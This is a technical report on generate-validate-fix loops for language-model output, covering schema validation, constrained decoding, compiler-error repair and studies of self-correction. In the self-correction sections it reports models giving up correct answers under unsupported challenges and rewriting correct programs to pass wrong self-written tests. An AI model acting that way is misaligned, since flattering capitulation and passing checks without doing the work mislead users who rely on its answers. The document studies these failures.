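# Generate-validate-fix loops with language-model agents: convergence, diagnostics and the limits of self-correction

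## What is a generate-validate-fix loop?

A generate-validate-fix loop is a way to get a language model to produce output that other software can use. The model produces an artifact, such as a JSON object (data written as plain text), a configuration file, a program or a proof. Ordinary code then checks the artifact. If the check fails, the code sends the errors back to the model, requests a corrected version and checks again. This continues until an artifact passes or the loop runs out of attempts.

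Software engineers often call a generate-validate-fix loop a repair loop. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) defines one as any workflow that generates, validates and repairs artifacts until it reaches a correct solution or a preset limit. However, the loop can only establish that the artifact passed the check, not that it is correct. How useful the result is depends largely on how closely the check matches what the user wanted.

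The validator is the code that checks an artifact, and the diagnostic is the report it returns when it rejects one. In a repair round, the loop calls the model once more with the rejected artifact and its diagnostic, then checks the new output. The repair budget is the maximum number of rounds, calls or tokens the loop may use.

The design depends on keeping the validator outside the model. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) built a loop in which only external checks, not the model's assessment of its own work, can accept an artifact. The alternative is one long prompt that asks the model to try, check itself and stop when it has finished. The model must then count its attempts, keep track of the task and judge whether it has finished, while also writing the answer.

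### The steps

The loop begins with an ordinary model call that produces an artifact. The validator either passes the artifact or returns a diagnostic. After a rejection, the loop either stops or calls the model again with a new prompt built from the task, the failed artifact and the diagnostic. The validator then runs the same check on the new artifact.

```
artifact = model(task)
previous = none
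for round in 0, 1, ..., budget:
    diagnostic = validate(artifact)
    if diagnostic is empty:
        return artifact                              # accepted
    if round == budget or diagnostic == previous:
        return hand_to_person(artifact, diagnostic)  # given up
    previous = diagnostic
    artifact = model(task, artifact, diagnostic)     # repair round
```

With a budget of 3, this code makes at most four model calls, one for the first generation and up to three for repairs. Comparing this budget with published limits therefore requires knowing whether those limits count calls or repairs. The four-call cap in Ray and Goyal's main experiment, for example, is equivalent to a budget of three repair rounds.

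Designers differ on what to put in the repair prompt. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) describes a control-engineering system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that sends back the original instructions, the error message and the whole failed file. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of tool-using AI agents, adds the exact text that broke the parser. The smallest version just continues the conversation. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a factorial function in a small programming language of their own, and their loop answered each syntax error with the error text and "Try again". The loop allowed up to five attempts, and the third one parsed.

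The loop takes the second exit in the pseudocode when it exhausts its budget or gets the same diagnostic twice in a row. The repeated-diagnostic rule comes from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rule engines. Some loops don't have this early stop, and many return an error at the limit instead of calling for help. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) tests a loop for clinical records with a limit of three, logs unresolved cases as failures, and proposes human review for them in real use.

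A model call can also fail outright, for example by timing out. Handschuh and colleagues treat this as a separate event. Their loop stops and records the reason, because there is no artifact to repair and no basis for a conclusion about the task.

### What a JSON Schema requires

For JSON artifacts the usual first check is a schema. JSON Schema is a notation, itself written in JSON, for describing which JSON data a program will accept. This one describes a room booking:

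```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "room":      { "enum": ["Birch", "Cedar", "Oak"] },
    "date":      { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "start":     { "type": "string", "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$" },
    "end":       { "type": "string", "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$" },
    "attendees": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 40 }
  },
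  "required": ["room", "date", "start", "end", "attendees"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The booking must be an object with exactly five fields. The room must be one of three names, the times must be written like 14:00, and the number of attendees must be a whole number from 1 to 40. An artifact that meets all these requirements is schema-valid.

The defaults are permissive. Without the `required` line, every field is optional, and even an empty object would pass, according to *object* in JSON Schema's official guide. Without the last line, the model could add fields that the schema doesn't define. Under the rules for the widely used 2020-12 version, set out in *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022), a validator does not enforce the `format` keyword by default, so the text "next Tuesday" would pass as a date. With enforcement switched on, the validator checks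 only syntax. It will reject an email address without an @ sign, but it won't check whether the mailbox exists.

A schema cannot express some conditions. It has no keyword that compares `end` with `start`, so a meeting that ends before it begins is valid. The JSON Schema guide, in *What is a schema?*, explains that a schema is data and by design cannot contain arbitrary code, so checking complex formats will probably take a second, semantic phase in a general-purpose language. In *JSON Schema*, the draft of a formal internet standard, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) specify that a validation keyword may accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself. Checking whether a room is free must therefore happen outside the schema. Someone writing a schema could copy each room's capacity into it with an if-then rule, but the copy would be out of date as soon as a capacity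 changed.

### A room for twelve people

Suppose that on Friday, 4 December 2026, a user writes: "Book a room for 12 people next Tuesday from 2 to 4 pm." The company has three rooms: Birch seats 8, Cedar 14 and Oak 30. The loop's validator applies the schema first. If the artifact passes, a second check compares it with the room catalogue and the calendar. The model produces these artifacts in turn:

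```
1  {"room": "Birch", "date": "2026-12-15", "start": "14:00", "end": "16:00", "attendees": "twelve"}
2  {"room": "Birch", "date": "2026-12-15", "start": "14:00", "end": "16:00", "attendees": 12}
3  {"room": "Cedar", "date": "2026-12-15", "start": "14:00", "end": "16:00", "attendees": 12}
```

The first artifact has an error of form. The schema requires an integer for `attendees` and the model wrote a word, so the diagnostic lists the field, the required type and the value received. (Constrained decoding, which blocks schema-breaking tokens as the model writes, can prevent this kind of error.) A programmer might prefer to convert "twelve" to 12 in code and avoid another model call. Handschuh and colleagues warn against such silent corrections. They don't allow the German "ja" to be read as "yes", because they consider this guessing, and they accept a correction without a new call only when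 trusted facts entail it.

The second artifact satisfies the schema but breaks a rule, because Birch seats 8 and is too small. The capacity is in the catalogue but not in the artifact or the schema, so only the second check can detect the problem. Its diagnostic gives the capacity and perhaps the rooms that are large enough, and the model switches to Cedar.

The third artifact passes every check. Cedar seats 14 and is free on 15 December from 2 to 4 pm. But the user asked for next Tuesday, which is 8 December. The date was wrong in the first draft and stayed wrong through two repair rounds because no diagnostic reported it. This is a semantic error, which means the content is wrong for the task although the artifact has the required form. To catch it, a validator would need the user's sentence and the date it was written, and would have to work out what "next Tuesday" means, which is the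 job the developer gave to the model.

### What different validators can detect

A validator can catch only errors that show up in the material it works from. The ranking here runs from the least material to the most, but only roughly, because a compiler and a room catalogue apply to different kinds of artifact.

| Validator | What it works from | Example it catches | Example it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
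| Parser | the text and a grammar | a missing bracket | "twelve" as a number of people |
| Schema | the parsed data and its declared shape | "twelve" where an integer belongs | a room that seats 8 |
| Compiler | the whole program and the declarations of the code it uses | a number passed where a list belongs | a loop that skips the last item |
| Domain verifier | facts and rules of the subject | Birch for 12 people | the wrong Tuesday |
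| Tests | the program's behaviour on chosen inputs | a wrong result on a tested input | a wrong result on any other input |
| Proof checker | a formal statement and every step of its proof | an invalid step | a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Second model as judge | the user's request in plain language | the wrong Tuesday | anything the judge misreads |

Garby and colleagues' factorial example shows the parser's limits. Their loop accepted a function because its syntax was valid, which was all the loop checked. The function takes two arguments, the number and a procedure for the recursive call, so it does not compute a factorial until someone applies the language's recursion operator to it. To validate what a function does, the researchers use a different loop with test cases.

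Tests and proofs check much more, but only against what someone wrote down. A proof checker covers every possible input rather than the handful that tests cover, but it can't check whether the formal statement captures what the person meant.

A second model is the only validator in the table that can read the request. However, it can misunderstand the request, and it may pass an artifact today that it rejects tomorrow. Using a model for the final check therefore gives up some of the reliability that was the reason for putting the validator outside the model. Handschuh and colleagues sort failed replies into six kinds. The rules can recognise and respond to five of them, such as wrong format or missing content. The sixth, "plausible but wrong", can't be detected from the reply alone, so they prescribe evidence from a source, a second reader or a person.

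### False acceptance and false rejection

The booking for 15 December is a false acceptance, meaning the validator accepted an artifact that is wrong for the task. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, in which the validator rejects a correct artifact.

If the validator accepts a wrong answer, the loop ends without a diagnostic, so the error goes unrepaired however large the budget is. This happened when Ray and Goyal tested a loop on 15 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Their loop checked each answer against one visible test and kept the full test suite for scoring. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, passed the visible test on all 15 tasks at the first attempt, but one of those answers then failed the full suite. The loop had already stopped after a single call, so the style of error report could not have affected the result.

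False rejections keep the loop running on an artifact that needed no repair. Ray and Goyal note that real validators can be incomplete or flaky (giving different verdicts on the same input). At best, a false rejection wastes a repair round, but the repair can also make a correct artifact wrong. Suppose the catalogue wrongly lists Cedar as seating 10. The validator would reject a correct booking, the model might respond by changing the number of attendees to 10, and the incorrect booking would pass.

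Adding checks usually reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Handschuh and colleagues report an invoice-payment agent from an October 2026 hackathon, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus v1.5. It was tested on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, and coded checks alone let 89 through. When either one could block a payment, none got through, but the agent also held up 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. On a blind run from before the team had added some of the checks, however, the combination paid 29 of 600 invoices that it should have refused. The seven delays in the first test do little harm, since a person can release the invoices later. The same arrangement would be a poor choice where a wrongful refusal is itself harmful, as with an emergency call.

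### Where the pattern came from

Before today's language models, systems that repaired a program after a failed check usually trained a separate model for the repairs. Three papers from the spring of 2023 used prompts alone. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside information about whether the answer was wrong, and it brought almost no gain on mathematics problems. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work between an actor, an evaluator and a "self-reflection" model that turns a bare failure signal into written advice for the next attempt. Its evaluators ranged from exact comparison with a known answer to tests that the model wrote for itself. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues,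 2023) is closest to what this report means by a generate-validate-fix loop. Where unit tests existed, it ran the program, returned the results to the model and repeated until the tests passed or the model reached the turn limit.

The loop is now routine. Coding agents run it whenever they edit a file, run the tests and edit again, and libraries that turn model replies into typed data use it to re-prompt the model after a schema error. The 2023 designs are also still in use. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) rebuilds Reflexion as a module for DSPy, a library for programming with language models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, lists the self-repair loop among current trends in how researchers use reasoning models.

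## Can errors of form be prevented while the model writes?

Errors of form can mostly be prevented in JSON. Constrained decoding blocks every token (a word or word fragment) that would break the schema, so it would have kept "twelve" out of the first room booking. Model providers now offer it as a standard feature. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* lists "No retries needed for schema violations" among the benefits.

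### How constrained decoding works

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and samples one token. Constrained decoding adds a filter between scoring and sampling.

Before generation starts, an engine compiles the schema into a form it can check each token against. The open-source engine Outlines translates the schema into a regular expression (a text pattern) and then into a finite-state machine, which lists the states the output can be in and the characters allowed next in each. XGrammar, another open-source engine, compiles a grammar instead. Grammar rules can refer to themselves, so they can describe objects nested inside objects to any depth.

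At each step the engine finds the tokens that cannot continue the text so far. It sets their scores to minus infinity, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes, which gives them zero probability. Dividing each remaining probability by their sum, Z, makes them add up to 1 again. In simplified notation, the rule that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out is:

```
P_C(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z    if the schema allows the token
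                         = 0                             otherwise

Z = sum of P(token | text so far) over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the model has written the booking up to `"attendees": ` and only four tokens have a real chance of coming next. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `12` | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83 |
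| `8` | 0.06 | yes | 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17 |
| `null` | 0.04 | no | 0 |

The mask has removed the quotation mark that would have opened "twelve", and 12 is now the most likely token. But the mask removes only errors of form, so the wrong number, 8, has also become almost three times as likely. If the model outputs 12, an engine that enforces the schema's maximum of 40 will block any further digit.

The filter adds little time in a good engine. *XGrammar* (2024) reports computing the mask in under 40 microseconds per token for JSON Schema. Compiling the schema can take longer. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema for XGrammar, but averages of 2 to 5 seconds for Outlines, with a worst case of 19.5 seconds. Constraints can also speed up generation, because the engine can insert text without running the model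 when only one continuation is legal, such as the name of the next required field.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The mask ensures only that the text so far can still become a valid object. If the output reaches its length limit before the object is complete, it won't parse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that masking raised the share of valid JSON outputs across six open-weight models from 65.0% to 96.2%. Truncation may account for some of the remaining 3.8%.

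The guarantee also covers only the schema features that the engine supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, function-calling data and configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. It tested six engines, allowing 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate an output. The open-source engines all ran the small model Llama 3.2 1B, but OpenAI's and Google's engines ran those companies' own models, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others.

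| Engine | Valid output, function-call schemas | Valid output, GitHub schemas with 30–100 fields | Valid output, GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields | Valid output among accepted schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% | 6% |
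| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% | under 1% | not reported |

All the engines handled simple function calls with little trouble, but long schemas caused problems. OpenAI's engine refused about nine in ten of the longest schemas and produced valid output for all the rest. Outlines accepted almost half of the longest schemas but timed out on most of those. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 of 45 feature categories, but it let some invalid data through in 38. Silently ignoring part of a schema is riskier than refusing it, because the developer learns of a refusal at once. The loop therefore still needs an ordinary schema check after generation.

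These figures are almost two years old, and the providers have since extended their support. Anthropic opened its version as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026 with support for more complex schemas, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The feature can enforce a schema on the model's answer or on the inputs of a tool call. It still has gaps, including a lack of support for numerical and string-length constraints, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. In the room booking, the decoder would make the model write an integer for `attendees` but would not keep it between 1 and 40.

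No engine can enforce a rule that the schema cannot express, so a booking can still end before it starts or be for a room that is already taken. Masking can also hide an error that ordinary validation would catch. If the user asks for "Maple", a room that doesn't exist, a model without a mask might write "Maple", and the validator would reject it. The mask forces the model to write Birch, Cedar or Oak instead, and the loop may well accept a booking for a room nobody asked for. A schema that allows a value such as "no match" lets the model indicate that no room fits the request.

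### Does forcing a format make the content worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) argued that strict output formats weaken a model's reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises the loss in reasoning performance as 10–30%. The proposed cause was that a JSON format may make the model fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning. Will Kurt replied in 2024 that the tests used poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues then reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with a schema that put a reasoning field before the answer. None of the four engines they used to enforce the schema lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

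Asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing it with a decoder mask are separate interventions, though the early debate often treated them as one. Lee and colleagues measured each on six open-weight models, using competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and the models made more mistakes where the length changed most. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked for a format. But when the decoder enforced XML on GPT-5.4-nano, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

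*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for one of the same models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON, mostly because answers ran into the token limit. The results probably differ because of the schemas. Lee and colleagues asked for a reasoning field and an answer, while Fan's prompt required fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and every step with its verification. Truncation doesn't explain all of the losses, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on the same problems. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

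The newest measurements, from October 2026, favour constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked generation on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Masked generation matched or beat unmasked generation when the schema also included something known about the answer, for example that it must have exactly four letters. Such limits on the answer improved performance by up to 17.4%, a larger gain than from enforcing the format alone.

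They also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that satisfies the constraint. The mask never removes any of that answer's tokens, and each step divides its probability by Z, which is at most 1. The proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer is fixed and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues instead tried to recover such answers before scoring them, which may be part of why they still found a small drop in performance.

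This difference in scoring matters for a repair loop. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the right output is 89000. A mask that blocks the comma could lead the model to write 890000 instead. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring counts both outputs as wrong, so the mask doesn't lower the score. In a loop, however, the validator would reject "89,000" and the model would probably fix it in one round, while 890000 would pass validation.

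Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. The method with the least overhead is to put a reasoning field before the answer in the schema. A second method is to apply the mask only after the reasoning ends, which added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. A third is to convert a finished free-form answer with another call, which uses roughly twice as many tokens. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the conversion call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11. Fan recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini by delaying the format. A forced function call did worst in Fan's tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and scored 10%, compared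 with 60% in free text.

### Catching compiler errors during an edit

Programs are harder to constrain than JSON. A grammar can prevent a missing bracket, but whether a function exists or takes a list depends on declarations elsewhere, often in other files. The usual approach is to let the agent finish its edit, then compile the code and start a repair round if there are errors.

*Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open-weight models of 30 to 120 billion parameters introduced and repaired compiler errors in the coding agent OpenCode. Of the attempts that produced a patch, 24–37% introduced at least one compiler error, and 30–74% of those still had one at the end. Sometimes the agent never compiled the broken file again. More than half of the repairs changed only one to five lines, and 40–60% of successful repairs needed changes only inside the original edit.

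Trellis repairs errors during the turn in which the model is writing. It streams the code to a modified compiler, which reports an error only when it classifies the error as one that no further code can remove, since a half-written function always looks wrong. Trellis then goes back to an earlier point, such as the end of a statement, and has the model continue from there. It inserts a code comment that warns about the error and blocks the last token of the failed continuation. If another retry seems likely to take more resources than an ordinary repair, Trellis returns the diagnostic to the agent instead. It also lets some errors stand, because an agent may call a function in one edit and define it in the next.

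On 318 C/C++ and TypeScript tasks, Trellis raised the share of files that compiled by 2.7 to 10.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of tests passed by 2.0 to 6.7 points. The weakest model gained most. Token use rose slightly. The share of tasks solved completely rose by at most 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. More programs could be tested, but a program that compiles can still be incorrect. Du and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may make fewer compilation errors.

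### What is left for the repair loop

With constrained decoding, the booking loop would in effect start at the second artifact, which puts 12 people in a room for 8. The loop would still need the room catalogue and the calendar, and a booking for the wrong Tuesday would still pass validation.

Chavan separated errors of form from errors of content in five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema brought all five to 100% schema validity on 14 tasks, from as low as 78.6%. It also corrected some content, such as a price that a model had written as the text "4.98" instead of a number. It did not help when Qwen3-0.6B had to search the web and then send an email, because the model produced only the search and a single call was valid under the schema. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

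Larger models also make errors of meaning in valid JSON. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had models translate questions about source code into a small JSON object, from which ordinary code built the database query. Two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters produced usable JSON every time without a mask, but only 55% and 58% of the results were right. Their accuracy was still 15 to 25 percentage points higher than when they wrote the query language directly. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, a third to a half of the attempts failed to run, so enforcing the format could help them more.

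Enforcement can also replace errors of form with errors of content. In *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), 22 models extracted data from emails with the schema in the prompt, first without and then with enforcement. Failed outputs fell from 1,597 to 18, while mistakes such as wrong values rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise occurred because an output that fails to parse has no fields to count as wrong. But the number of perfect results also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. The effect depended on the model. Under enforcement, DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters made errors in fewer test cases, whereas the 14-billion version's perfect results fell from 433 to 364. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons before it answers, and a mask that applies from the first token would prevent that.

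## Can a model correct its output without an outside check?

A model can sometimes correct its output without an outside check, but not reliably enough to replace the check. In 2023, models that reconsidered their answers to reasoning problems usually got fewer right. Many newer models get more right after reconsidering, especially when an answer is easy to check, but they still change some correct answers to wrong ones.

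Developers are most tempted to use self-correction for errors that no validator reports, such as the wrong date in the room booking. They might add a step that asks the model to review its own work. The model would then have to detect that there is an error, trace it to the date and work out the right one. In an ordinary repair round, the validator has already detected the error and often located it.

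### The 2023 result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for at most two rounds. Earlier studies that reported large gains from this procedure had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with the answer key and then without it, in which case the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer.

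| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, with oracle | After two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the oracle, accuracy cannot fall, because the loop never revises a correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, the oracle also narrows the choice by ruling out an option in each extra round. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out, two extra guesses would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

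Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 kept its mathematics answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the wrong options, which often sound relevant. A request to find problems can push the model towards one of them. Rewording the request changed the size of the loss, but GPT-4-Turbo still fell from 91.5% on GSM8K to 90% or 91% with each of three wordings.

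Huang and colleagues traced other reported gains to a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine experiment, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When the researchers added the word "all" to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%. Extra model calls can also help without any correction. On GSM8K, a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the same model, using the same number of responses, scored 83.0%.

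### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five tasks, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution. For the fifth, a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

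Of the five models Tyen and colleagues tested, the best, GPT-4, correctly located the error or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases. The models were also poor at noticing that an error existed. When the researchers counted any reported mistake as a judgment that the final answer was wrong, many models had a lower combined accuracy score than a rule that called every answer wrong.

To test repair, they gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. Their program cut the solution off just before the wrong step, then had the model write a different step and continue. Depending on the task, this fixed 18–44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 0–11% of the correct ones. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5–22% of the wrong answers. The experiment tested only a new attempt from the right place, without an explanation of the error, so a diagnostic that explains the problem could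 do more.

In simulations, a locator that was right about 60–70% of the time was enough for the share of wrong answers fixed to exceed the share of correct answers spoiled on most tasks. Whether overall accuracy improves also depends on how many answers were correct to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the object-tracking task, the same repair procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%, because a strong model has many more correct answers to lose.

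### What happens when someone asks "Are you sure?"

A model that cannot judge its own answer may take a request for review as a sign that the answer is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without giving evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

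The drop in accuracy depended on the wording of the challenge. It was 8 points after "Are you sure?" and 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" It also varied by model. GPT-4 changed 13% of its answers and lost 6 points, while Claude 1.3 changed 62% and lost 35. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, so the changes were not random. But accuracy still fell, because most of the first answers were correct and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

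In a repair loop, a false rejection puts the model in a similar position. It may be harder to resist than the challenges Laban and colleagues used, because it comes with a specific complaint.

### When self-correction can work

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks using only feedback they had been prompted to write. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback from elsewhere, so the bottleneck was producing the feedback. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from a dependable outside source, such as a code interpreter, or when models had been trained for it on a large scale, often with more than 100,000 examples.

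Self-correction also worked on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four given numbers to make 24, it only has to redo the arithmetic to check an answer. The date in the room booking is no easier to check than to produce, because both depend on how the model reads "next Tuesday".

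Kamoi and colleagues also say that a fair test must let the model use the same resources for its first answer as for its correction. If a system searches the web only when correcting, its improvement may come mostly from the search rather than from revision. Code, by contrast, can't be run until the model has written it, so the gains of a loop that executes code are easier to credit to the loop.

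### When the model writes its own tests

Code execution is an outside check only if the tests are right. Developers often have no tests for a new function, so they ask the model to write some. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with the benchmarks' own. Each model wrote ten tests per problem and then had up to two repair rounds, with a diagnostic that gave the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The results below are for HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval programming exercises with many more tests.

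| Model | First program | After repair with the benchmark's tests | After repair with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

GPT-4o gave the correct expected output in 89.8% of the tests it wrote for HumanEval, but only 59% of the problems had entirely correct expected outputs. On exercises this easy, a failure was more often caused by a wrong test than by a wrong program, and the model then changed a correct program to pass the wrong test. More detailed diagnostics made this worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a final score of 86.6% when told only that its program had failed, compared with 79.3% when also shown the wrong expected output.

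The errors cluster, probably on problems that GPT-4o misunderstood. If they had been spread evenly over the tests, only about a third of the problems would have had ten correct tests. When a problem is misunderstood, a program and its tests can contain the same misreading, and the loop then accepts a wrong program.

A failing test is better evidence of a bug on harder problems, because more of the programs are wrong. With pass-or-fail feedback on 450 competition problems, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1%, but none of the other three models gained. Chen and colleagues then removed the expected outputs and showed the models the values of the program's variables as it ran. The interpreter produces those values, so they are correct even if the model has misunderstood the task. All four models gained on the competition problems, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

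### How much of the 2023 result still holds

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, is no longer true as a general statement. Their explanation, that models cannot reliably judge their own answers, has held up better.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their answers without feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. These problems can be very hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires substituting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

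The same procedure achieved less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it abandoned more than 60% of the answers it had got right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on this test, gained only about one percentage point.

When smaller and open models revise their own answers, they are about as likely to lower their accuracy as not. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on up to three benchmarks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark combinations. One of the largest gains was on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Geng and colleagues had measured 80.1% for the same model on that test without revision, so most of the gain probably made up for a poor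 first attempt. Revision also changed 19% of the model's correct GSM8K answers to wrong ones. On a reading-comprehension test, Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least.

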